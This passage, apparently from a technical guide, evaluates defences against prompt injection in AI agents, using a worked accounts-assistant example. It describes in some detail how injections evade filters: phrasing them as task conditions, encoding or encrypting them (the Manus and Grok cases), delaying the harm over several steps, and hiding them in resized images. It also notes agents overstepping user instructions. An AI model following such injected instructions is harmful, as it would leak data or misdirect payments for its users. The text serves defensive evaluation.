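Results for sandwiching vary between studies. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six prompt-wording and filter defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks and reported their effect on three open models. It used its own variants of four attacks, none of which adapted to the defences. On Qwen3-14B, the attacks succeeded in 82% of scenarios with no defence, 83% with sandwiching and 89% with spotlighting. On the other two models, they succeeded in at least 97% of scenarios with no defence, and no defence brought either model below 98%. The filters were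 crude (a keyword list and a second model acting as judge), so the results don't count against PIGuard. They do mean that a team should measure the effect of prompt wording on its own model instead of assuming that it helps.

Zhu and colleagues had more success with a detector that reads the model's internal activity just as the tool's output arrives. On Qwen3-8B, it caught 97% of hijacked runs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. However, they trained and tested it on the same four types of attack, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch a new type. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, not just its output.

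### Instructions that read like part of the job

Most of the rewordings that He and colleagues' search found no longer looked like commands. Some read like a record of a decision the team had already made, and others like an urgent notice about the current task. A filter trained on commands gave these texts a low score. Meta-SecAlign, whose training examples were also commands, failed for much the same reason. Against defences that relied on prompt wording, the injection could keep the label "data" and be written as data that mattered to the task. DataSentinel's check, in which a model has to repeat a secret word, failed when the injected text asked for the normal routine to finish first, because the secret word then appeared as expected.

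An attacker can also present the action he wants as a condition of the task. Genuine invoices often set conditions, such as quoting an order number or confirming delivery before paying. A useful accounts assistant follows them, so it has good reason to accept an extra condition from a supplier. Trail of Bits, a security firm, used fake security checks and other pretexts to get the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to send out private Gmail data.

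Attacks range from a plain order to the model, which every filter on the market should catch, to a forged invoice, which contains no instruction at all. Past some point between these, the text alone no longer shows whether it is an injection. For example, whether the assistant should confirm delivery with a certain address depends on who owns the address. A team can ask a filter's vendor how many of the attacks in its test set contain no command. If none do, the filter's score covers only the attacks that are easy to catch.

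### Text that the filter cannot decode

A filter checks a document in the form it arrives in. If the agent later decodes the document, it acts on text the filter never checked.

This happened in the Manus case. According to TechRadar, Salt Labs first emailed an ordinary hidden instruction, and Manus flagged it as malicious. But the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it. The model had no effective resistance of its own in that test, so the defence depended entirely on the detector. The researchers then tried disguising the instruction in various encodings until they found one rare enough for the detector to miss. While decoding the email, Manus ran their code on a server before the warning appeared.

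The flaw is no longer exploitable, but the case shows two faults that a team can look for in any product. First, the agent may be able to decode text that the detector can't read. Second, the agent may act before the detector returns its result, in which case even a detector that recognises every attack can fail to prevent any. The mail team can check for the second fault safely by sending a harmless message that the filter is certain to flag, then looking in the logs for any tool call made before the flag.

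Encryption makes injected instructions harder for a filter to detect. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, in which the victim only has to ask for a summary of a web page. The page contains encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. A filter that only classifies text can't run code, so it can't decrypt the instructions to check them. Grok can, and when it does, the instructions appear as the output of its own tool. Adversa AI argues that a model treats such output as more trustworthy than a stranger's web page. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer the source of a text from cues other than its role tag, although nobody has shown that this happens inside Grok.

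In Adversa AI's demonstration, the instructions made Grok collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and the prompts from the conversation, and send them to an outside address. Grok did this without asking for confirmation or showing a warning. It had all three elements of the lethal trifecta in one session.

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. The company says xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its account the next day without the working attack text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, also reported that Grok was still leaking data at the time.

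Adversa AI sells a product that it says blocks such attacks. It gives no success rates, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how often it works. The same method once got Google's Gemini to produce forbidden content, which is a jailbreak rather than an indirect injection. Its success rate against Gemini had dropped sharply by August, and Adversa AI can't tell whether Google changed the filters or the model. In the Gemini attack, the model also encrypted its answer, so the output filter had nothing readable to check either.

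Rejecting everything unreadable is a poor solution because ordinary business documents contain encoded parts. Adversa AI recommends reviewing an encrypted passage that comes with decryption instructions, but never blocking it automatically. For the accounts assistant, it is simpler to ask why it should be able to run code, since paying invoices doesn't require it.

### Harm that comes several steps later

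Most attacks in the standard benchmarks demand a forbidden action immediately. This gives a defence two clues: an instruction unrelated to the task and a sudden break in the sequence of tool calls. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested attacks without these clues. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the malicious goal looked like part of a plausible task, with several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. They kept the goal, the tool and the place of the injection the same.

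The number of successful attacks out of 48 rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign and from 7 to 16 against PIGuard. Against TSGuard, which checks each proposed tool call, it rose from 4 to 26, hardly better than no defence. The paper gives these figures as rates. A check on single steps may pass every step of an attack if each is reasonable given the one before. TSGuard's result is the most worrying of the three, because checking each step seems the natural defence against an attack that unfolds in steps.

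The experiment is small, and its designers were building a competing defence. They also changed the phrasing and the timing together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the delay alone. When they later sorted a larger set of attacks by length of delay, PIGuard's failure rate rose from 26% for the shortest delays to 42% for the longest, which suggests that delay matters.

An attacker can also split the intent between sources. Suppose one supplier email defines a harmless-looking term, and an invoice a week later uses it. A filter that checks each document separately finds nothing wrong, because only the agent's input contains both. The ledger comments that the clerk copies from suppliers' emails would be a convenient place for the first half. Researchers have measured this much less than anything else here. He and colleagues say that their tests, like current benchmarks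 generally, cover one injection in one session and leave out attacks that work through memory, changing context or later sessions. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence about those attacks. When reviewing a filter, the team should record whether it checks one message, the whole session or everything the agent has stored.

### Images and other formats

A text classifier doesn't check images. If a supplier sends a scanned invoice and the model can read images, the words in the scan may reach the model unchecked. Converting the scan to text first helps only if the conversion extracts the same words the model would read.

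A filter may not check the same image that the model receives. Many systems resize a picture before passing it to the model, so the model receives a different picture from the one a person or filter checked. Trail of Bits describes exploiting this resizing against Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant, the agent platform Genspark and other products in live use. Encrypted instructions create the same mismatch, but the image attack doesn't need a code tool.

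The record for the accounts assistant includes the assumption that the filter reads the text inside attachments. The harmless-phrase test from the previous section checks this for one file type, and should ideally be repeated with each format the agent accepts, including a photograph of a page, a spreadsheet with a hidden sheet and a document with white text on a white background. If the filter misses the phrase in one of these formats, the agent could stop accepting that format from outside, unless suppliers use it.

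### A test in which only the output filter held

One study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, seems to offer strong support for the output filter. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacker sent ten messages, kept the best and used a language model to rework them for the next round. Attacker and chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

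There were nine configurations. One had no defence, six had a single defence, one had everything together, and one had everything except the output filter. A configuration counted as broken when the chatbot gave away all three secrets or nearly the whole prompt. The input filter, which combined fixed patterns with a model as classifier, broke after 39 rounds, and a plain instruction never to reveal credentials broke after 49. Markers around the user's text lasted 84 rounds. A statement in the prompt that system text had top priority lasted 247, and sandwiching 277. (The paper calls the priority statement "instruction hierarchy", but it involved no training, so its failure says nothing about models trained on one.)

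Only the two configurations with the output filter leaked nothing. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing a string from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. Either way, no run had a leak.

The explanation is sound, though limited. An attacker can ask for a password in endless ways, but a string comparison only has to check for the password itself. Persuading the model to do something doesn't change how the comparison works.

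But the score was bound to be good, because the program that counted leaks used exact matching, as the filter did. The filter therefore blocked more or less what the program would have counted. If the chatbot had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

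The experiment also didn't measure the protection most agents need. The attacker was the user, talking directly to a chatbot with no tools or planted documents, and the harm was a leaked secret. In the accounts assistant, the worst harm is a payment into the wrong account, and a payment order contains no forbidden string. An exact-match filter could stop the assistant from mailing out a password but not the ledger's contents, because the assistant quotes amounts and account numbers to suppliers every day. Even passwords are better kept out of the prompt and held by the tools, as Deep and colleagues themselves recommend.

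When the paper's defences were tested together, without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks got something out of the chatbot. The worst of them scored 0.10, and a single leaked secret scores 0.30, so no leak of a secret was detected, although each of those defences had failed on its own. This was a single run with an imperfect scorer, but it supports keeping the weak defences as long as nobody relies on them.

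They also tested three models with no added defence, leaving the makers' safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. The gap suggests a large difference in trained resistance, but each model had to attack itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker attacker.

### Training against a moving attacker: RETA and CoDeL

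If training a model to resist injected instructions fails because the training examples are too narrow, developers can use a wider range of examples. Two methods from 2026 do this by training the defended model against an attacker that keeps changing.

RETA, a defence by He and colleagues, requires the model to write a short piece of reasoning before each tool call. The reasoning must point out anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect the agent, and show that the planned calls follow from the user's task alone. The check therefore depends on whether the user's request justifies the action, not on how the text looks, and the attacker can't rewrite that request.

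In the first of two training stages, an attacking model writes injections against an undefended agent. In a pilot run that rewarded only success, the attacker settled on two templates that worked, and the defended model trained on them got worse against an unfamiliar family of attacks (from 25.7% to 30.7%). RETA therefore also rewards novelty. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and the system gives a higher reward the less that description is explained by a growing dictionary of known strategies. In the second stage, the defended model trains on all the injections that worked. It earns separate rewards for not completing the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for reasoning that meets the two conditions.

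On the 40 vulnerable cases, the six adaptive methods succeeded on average 2.9% of the time against RETA on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without the defence. Clean utility fell by only one point on Qwen and three on Llama. But these averages understate the risk from an attacker who can try all six methods. On Qwen, 2.9% is seven successes in 240 attempts, and the best single method had three of them, so such an attacker would have succeeded in between three and seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%. The attacks were also not especially strong, since they averaged only 32.1% on Qwen with no defence, on cases chosen for being vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' attacks did far better against other defences.

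In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. The reward was based on the whole run and did not check each action against the reasoning before it. In other failures, the model distrusted data it needed and abandoned the user's task. Under adaptive attack, RETA completed 55.8% of user tasks on Qwen, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign.

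The second failure is serious for the accounts assistant because the employee's request doesn't specify the amount or the payee, which have to come from the invoice. If the model uses the invoice's values, a forged account number gets through, and if it refuses to use them, the bill goes unpaid. Reasoning about the task can rule out a payment that nobody asked for, but it can't show whether an account number is genuine.

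CoDeL, the method of Yang and colleagues, focuses on delayed attacks. In each round, a search program tries combinations of injection point, method and wording against the current version of the model. It favours successful attacks with the longest delay between the agent reading the injection and taking its first step towards the attacker's goal. The model then trains on its failures, which stops some of the attacks from working, and the next round begins. The scoring deliberately penalises mistakes more than it rewards successes. The model gains 2 points for refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying one. It also gains 1.2 for progress on the user's task and loses 2.5 for a wasted step, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

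On AgentDojo tasks with the model Qwen2.5-7B, CoDeL cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. Clean utility rose from 63.2% to 77.9%, presumably because the training also gave the model practice at the tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, CoDeL's attack success rate was 5.1%. Meta-SecAlign (2.5%) and MELON (1.7%) let fewer attacks through on that model but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Against two sets of adaptive attacks that CoDeL had not trained on, one of them from AutoDojo, the rates were 8.1% and 12.4%, about two to three times the headline 4.2%. These two rates are a better guide to what an unfamiliar attacker would achieve.

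Yang and colleagues used language models to simulate the tools and to judge whether each attack succeeded, although AgentDojo's designers had deliberately avoided model judges. The results for both RETA and CoDeL come from tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind commercial agents. Yang and colleagues say they don't know whether larger models would notice a delayed attack sooner or be more easily persuaded by it.

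The CoDeL paper also contains the closest thing to an outside check on RETA. Yang and colleagues retrained RETA in their own setup and measured an attack success rate of 11.9% on AgentDojo, compared with the 2.9% that He and colleagues had reported for static attacks. The model, training data and judge all differed, and Yang and colleagues had a rival method to promote, so the higher figure doesn't refute the lower one. But the gap does show that a buyer can't count on a published rate carrying over to another system. A company that rents a closed model generally can't apply either method, since both alter the model's weights. It can ask the vendor whether the training included attacks that contain no command, arrive encoded or do harm only after several steps.

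## Checking defences that limit what the agent can do

Unlike filters and trained resistance, system-level defences don't need to recognise an injection. For example, the accounts assistant's payment service refuses to pay any account that isn't in the ledger. A supplier's injected text might be a plain order, an encrypted block or a plausible remark about the task, but the service never reads it. The service looks up the account that the model proposes to pay, so the rewordings that got past the filters make no difference. But somebody has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and many of the remaining weaknesses come from that decision.

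*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces these defences to the reference monitor, a 1970s term for a component that checks access to a system against a policy. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this principle, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. A team can check any product against these three requirements. A payment check that the assistant can avoid by calling the bank directly fails the first, and a check that consists of another language model does badly on the third.

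### How CaMeL runs a request

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that has tools but never reads untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the paper found a flaw in his proposal. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The model without tools has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The model with tools then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the injection.

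CaMeL closes this hole by keeping track of where the address came from.

1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the content that the tools will return. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
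3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. (The paper calls these labels "capabilities".) A value derived from another inherits its labels, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against the policy for that tool. The policy might always allow reading mail, but allow sending it only to trusted recipients. If the check fails, the call doesn't run, or the user has to approve it.

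This general technique is called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that also makes labels follow the data and uses fixed rules to enforce policies on those labels.

Labels that record who may read a value would also help prevent a dishonest supplier from obtaining a rival's prices by email, a risk that the accounts assistant's record left open. If a label restricted those prices to accounts staff and the rival, the policy check could refuse to send them to any other supplier. This works only if somebody has attached the right label.

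### Paying the bill in a file

Suppose an employee saves an invoice and tells the accounts assistant, "Pay the bill in this file." CaMeL's planning model writes a program that reads the file, has the second model extract the account number, the amount and the reference, and passes them to the payment tool. A supplier wrote the file, so the file and the three values extracted from it are untrusted.

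The table works through what would follow from this design. It does not report a test.

| What the attacker puts in the file | What happens |
|---|---|
| An order to email the ledger to an outside address | No email goes out. The program has no line that sends email, and the model that reads the file has no tools |
| An order to make a second payment | No second payment, for the same reason |
| The attacker's account number in place of the supplier's | It depends on the payment policy |
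| The right account number with an inflated amount | The assistant overpays, unless the policy also limits amounts |
| A false note that the supplier has changed banks | If the program shows the note to the employee, the employee may believe it |

The third row is the difficult one because the honest account number and the forged one both come from untrusted text. The company could refuse every account number from such text, but that would block every honest bill along with the forgery, and someone would have to approve each payment by hand. If the policy instead trusts any file that the employee points to, both the honest bill and the forged one get paid.

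The company's existing rule that the account must be in the ledger works better because it blocks a stranger's account number whatever the file contains. But the file still determines which supplier gets paid and how much, so a dishonest supplier in the ledger can bill for paper it never delivered. To catch that, the company has to compare the invoice with its orders and deliveries, because a label showing where the invoice came from doesn't show whether the paper arrived.

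Much the same thing happened in a test of ROPE, a newer defence from the group behind AutoDojo. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to download an electricity bill and pay it, with no attack under way. The agent took the account number and amount from the bill and called the payment tool. ROPE refused the call because the account number appeared only in the bill, so the bill was never paid. It would have refused a forged number for the same reason.

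### What CaMeL guarantees

The CaMeL paper claims "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". These guarantees mean that untrusted content can't add a tool call to the program, and that no tool call runs if the labels on its arguments violate the policy for that tool. They don't ensure that a permitted value is correct. A program can also contain a choice that depends on untrusted content, for example "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar". The sender can then influence whether that step runs, but not which other steps the program contains.

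The protection depends on several conditions.

- The request must be the user's own. If an employee pastes a supplier's paragraph into it, the planning model reads that paragraph as trusted text.
- The labels must be right when data enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues found the assignment of these first labels under-specified in every system they surveyed.
- Every tool call must go through the interpreter, and the interpreter must work correctly.
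- The policies must forbid what the user would want forbidden. People have to write and maintain them, which the CaMeL paper counts among the system's limitations.
- When a policy leaves a decision to the user, the user must decide well. The paper itself warns of fatigue from repeated requests for approval.

Even when all these conditions hold, CaMeL doesn't cover attacks whose only effect is a false summary or bad advice. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes them.

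CaMeL also has side channels, which leak information without any labelled value leaving the system. Suppose an assistant opens a supplier's web page only if the ledger shows that the supplier's bill is overdue. The page address is public, so the policy allows the request, but a supplier watching its own web server learns that its bill is overdue. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels against its own system. One uses an indirect dependency like the one in this example. In the other, the attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops or continues reveals something private.

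No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks there, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It completed none of the more open-ended tasks in the ROPE comparison.

### Progent, DRIFT and ROPE

CaMeL has to write its program before it reads anything, which doesn't suit a request such as "do what Alice's email asks". Three other systems let the agent run in its usual loop and check each tool call as the agent makes it.

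*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to one person. Software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injection has manipulated the model that proposes the changes.

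On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions in that experiment. The result therefore shows how well the model wrote the rules, but it shows little about the value of the approval step, whose guarantee matters only in deployments where someone sometimes refuses a request.

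*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a plan with a judge. A model uses only the user's request to write a list of the tool calls the task should need and a checklist of their arguments. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injection that tries to book one from London to New York uses the expected tool but fails the checklist. When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT lets it make calls that only read data. For calls that change data or contact someone else, a second model judges whether they serve the user's intention. If it judges that they don't, the user has to approve them.

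A third model filters what the tools return, removing instructions that conflict with the user's request. It has the same weaknesses as other filters, but it can catch a planted hotel recommendation that checks on tool calls would miss because it would appear only in the agent's final answer.

A plan made too early can cause harm by itself. In one of the ROPE group's tests, a user asked the agent to summarise a document that Lily had shared and to email her the summary. The model wrote DRIFT's checklist before reading Lily's email, so it guessed her address. DRIFT then refused her real address, and the summary went to the guessed one.

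ROPE traces where each argument in a tool call came from. During setup, a model lists every tool that can change something or send data out, its sensitive arguments (such as a payee), and a default rule for each. People then review the list. For each task, another model reads only trusted input, mainly the user's request, and adjusts the rules. Software then does the checking without a model, by looking for the proposed value in trusted text: the request itself, messages from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or protected fields in the user's own records. The whole value has to appear there, so a trusted mention of "notevil.com" doesn't permit "evil.com".

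Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach an argument guarded in this way, and that rewording an injection can't change the decision on a given value. The proofs assume that the platform reports senders truthfully, that the list of tools and arguments is complete, and that the trusted records stay uncorrupted. The last assumption requires that any tool that writes to a record needs a rule at least as strict as the rules that later rely on that record. Checking for this would have exposed the problem with the tool for updating suppliers' contact details, which let the assistant change the bank details that its payment rule depended on.

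Delaying the harm doesn't help an attacker get past a check on where a value came from, because the delay doesn't change the value's origin. Ma and colleagues tested attacks that spread their goal over several steps, on three agent models. The attacks succeeded between 28.7% and 71.0% of the time without a defence, and never with ROPE. On one of the models, they still succeeded 15.1% of the time against Progent and 25.4% against DRIFT.

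| Defence | Where the rules come from | What decides on a tool call | How a model's mistake could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | People write the policies; a model writes the plan from the request | The interpreter checks the labels on each argument | A wrong plan, or a wrong value extracted from a document |
| Progent | A model writes them from the request, then updates them from tool outputs | Software compares the call with the rules | Rules that permit too much |
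| DRIFT | A model writes a plan and checklist from the request | A comparison with the plan; a model judges departures | Approval of a harmful departure |
| ROPE | People review default rules; a model adjusts them for each request | Software looks for the value in trusted text | A rule that the model loosened by mistake |

### Sandboxes, credentials and outgoing connections

Ordinary security controls apply the same principle regardless of the task. Microsoft's *Information flow control* offers a rule of thumb for how strict they should be: an attacker can use an injection to make the agent do anything it could do in response to a user's prompt. If the assistant's bank login can create new payees, the team should assume that an injection in a supplier's email can create them too, even if no employee has ever asked the assistant to do so.

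A sandbox helps if an attacker gets the agent to run code. It doesn't prevent misuse of the tools the agent needs for its job, so a sandboxed accounts assistant can still pay the wrong bill.

Narrow credentials reduce what those tools can do. The payment login could be limited to creating payments up to a fixed amount into accounts already in the ledger, with no power to edit the ledger or see payroll. The model should also have no direct access to the login itself. A Sophos article, also carried by SC Media, describes an arrangement in which the agent calls a tool by name and a separate process supplies the password. This keeps the password out of the text that the model reads. But if the agent still writes the web request, an attacker can get it to address the request to his own server, and the separate process will attach the password.

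Sophos' remedy is to stop the agent from writing network requests. The agent can choose only a tool and its parameters. A separate process holds the password, makes each request in a fixed form, and connects only to addresses on that tool's list. Sophos found no single project that offered all of this ready-made.

Limits on outgoing connections would also stop the assistant from sending the ledger to an unknown website, but not from putting part of it into an email to a permitted supplier. A network rule has to allow every connection that any legitimate task needs, so a rule made for one task can be much tighter. The two kinds of rule work well together. Progent, for example, lets a company set fixed rules that task-specific rules can't relax.

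### What still gets through

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests with fixed attack texts, across two benchmarks and several agent models. In 21 of them, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a colleague, Alice, a summary of an article, and the article contained an instruction to send her a phishing link. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice. It had no trusted text to compare the message body with, because the body can legitimately contain almost anything.

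The accounts assistant has the same weakness. A hostile invoice might get it to write to an honest supplier from the company's real address and tell them to log in to a fraudulent "payment portal". The supplier is in the ledger, the assistant is supposed to write to suppliers, and the message contains no private data.

In another 7 cases, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text the attacker could write, as in the bill example. Progent has a similar limit, as Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

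In the other 23 successful attacks, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote, without any harmful tool call. Limits on tool calls can't prevent this, or stop an employee from acting on a false answer about a supplier's bank details.

A defence can also fail because its policy permits too much. A buyer may overlook this when a vendor describes its enforcement as deterministic, which means only that the software applies its rules the same way every time. Ma and colleagues measured how much the rules matter by keeping ROPE's checking software and changing only the policy. Attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence, 30.6% when the policy accepted any value found in the agent's environment, and 0.3% with ROPE's normal rules. Accepting only values in the user's request reduced the rate to zero, but halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

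An incomplete policy also leaves gaps. If the team marks the payee as sensitive but forgets the payment's reference line, an attacker can still use that line to send out a password. The team can look for such omissions by checking what an attacker could do with each argument of every tool on its map, taking each argument on its own.

The models that help write or apply the rules are another weak point, even when they never see the attacker's text. Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8, which adjusts ROPE's rules for each request, with cheaper models. Over 60 tasks, Opus had loosened 2 rules, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Gemini loosened the rules only because it misjudged what users were asking for. When the software ignored every loosened rule, no attack succeeded with any of the models, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of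 ordinary tasks with the cheaper models, against 36.7% with Opus in the normal configuration.

Progent applies a rule change without approval if the new rules permit fewer calls than the old ones, but the narrower rules can still allow a payment to an attacker. Suppose the first rules let the assistant pay any account, because the account number is in an invoice it hasn't read yet. The assistant then reads a forged invoice, and the model proposes to allow payments only to the account on that invoice. This change narrows the rules, so it takes effect automatically. A fixed rule that restricts payments to accounts in the ledger would block the payment.

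### Use in products

The Sophos article states that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs the model's loop) had adopted CaMeL or Willison's two-model design, and it names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. It also states that no CaMeL implementation was ready for production. The article was online by mid-May 2026, so it doesn't cover developments later that year.

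A major vendor now offers information-flow control, although not CaMeL itself. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Each piece of content carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private, and the labels pass through tool calls automatically. The announcement doesn't show how many deployed agents use FIDES, but it says that most agents in production still rely on a defensive system prompt or a homemade list of permitted actions. Developers who adopt FIDES should check its default settings. According to Narisetty and colleagues, content with a missing label counts as trusted, so a newly connected mailbox that nobody labelled would get no protection.

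Google has added a "User Alignment Critic" to Chrome's browser agent and says that CaMeL and the two-model design partly inspired it. The critic is a separate Gemini model that checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic sees only metadata about the action and can veto it, and Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. Keeping the web page away from the critic makes the critic harder to attack. But a model still judges each action, whereas CaMeL applies a fixed policy to labelled values, so CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over to Chrome. A buyer offered a "CaMeL-inspired" product should ask which component can refuse a payment and whether it is a language model.

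## Checking human approval, tools and memory

CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT all leave the decision to the user when their rules can't settle whether an action should go ahead. A test of the model alone leaves out that user and other things a deployed agent depends on, such as connectors that another company maintains, the software that delivers the user's requests, and notes saved in earlier sessions.

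### How people approve

Human approval protects an agent only if the person reads each request, can tell from it what will happen, and refuses when something is wrong. Coding agents ask for approval often, which makes them a good test of whether people do this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

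Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, so a clerk who pays real bills may well do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall within a session, because the stakes didn't change. Many users also stop reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had chosen to approve everything automatically.

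An obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a version of this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

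The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. No attacker was involved, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study doesn't show that fewer prompts cause worse decisions. It does suggest that "ask" is a poor setting for anything a company already knows it would refuse. For the accounts assistant, the rule for payments to accounts outside the ledger should be "never".

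Anthropic's own remedy is to replace the person with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent for more than the user meant. That version was given only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that hostile text in a document couldn't influence it. In an accounts department, such a classifier would receive a request to pay an invoice and then the payment, with nothing to show whether the account number came from the ledger or from a forged invoice.

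Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This seems at odds with the 13.6% figure, but people don't approve everything so readily. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They presumably reject some plans because of their quality, not their safety. Still, people probably check more carefully when they are asked rarely and understand the question.

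A company can measure how often its own staff catch bad requests. For example, the finance team could occasionally show an approver a payment request that breaks a known rule, after checking that the payment service would reject it anyway, and count how often the approver refuses. Even without such a test, approvals that take two seconds are a warning sign.

### What the approval box leaves out

Even an attentive approver cannot catch a harmful action if the approval prompt omits the information that reveals it. In an example from *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a user asks a browser agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button reads "Save draft", but clicking it sends the money to a stranger. The user approves a confirmation based on the button's label because it matches the request, whereas one based on the data the browser is about to send would show a transfer,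 its payee and its amount. Buyers should therefore ask what a product builds its approval text from, because an attacker can influence text that comes from the web page or the model's own description.

Even seeing the exact request is sometimes not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that the user forbade sending it.

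They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval boxes.

| What the box showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
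| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

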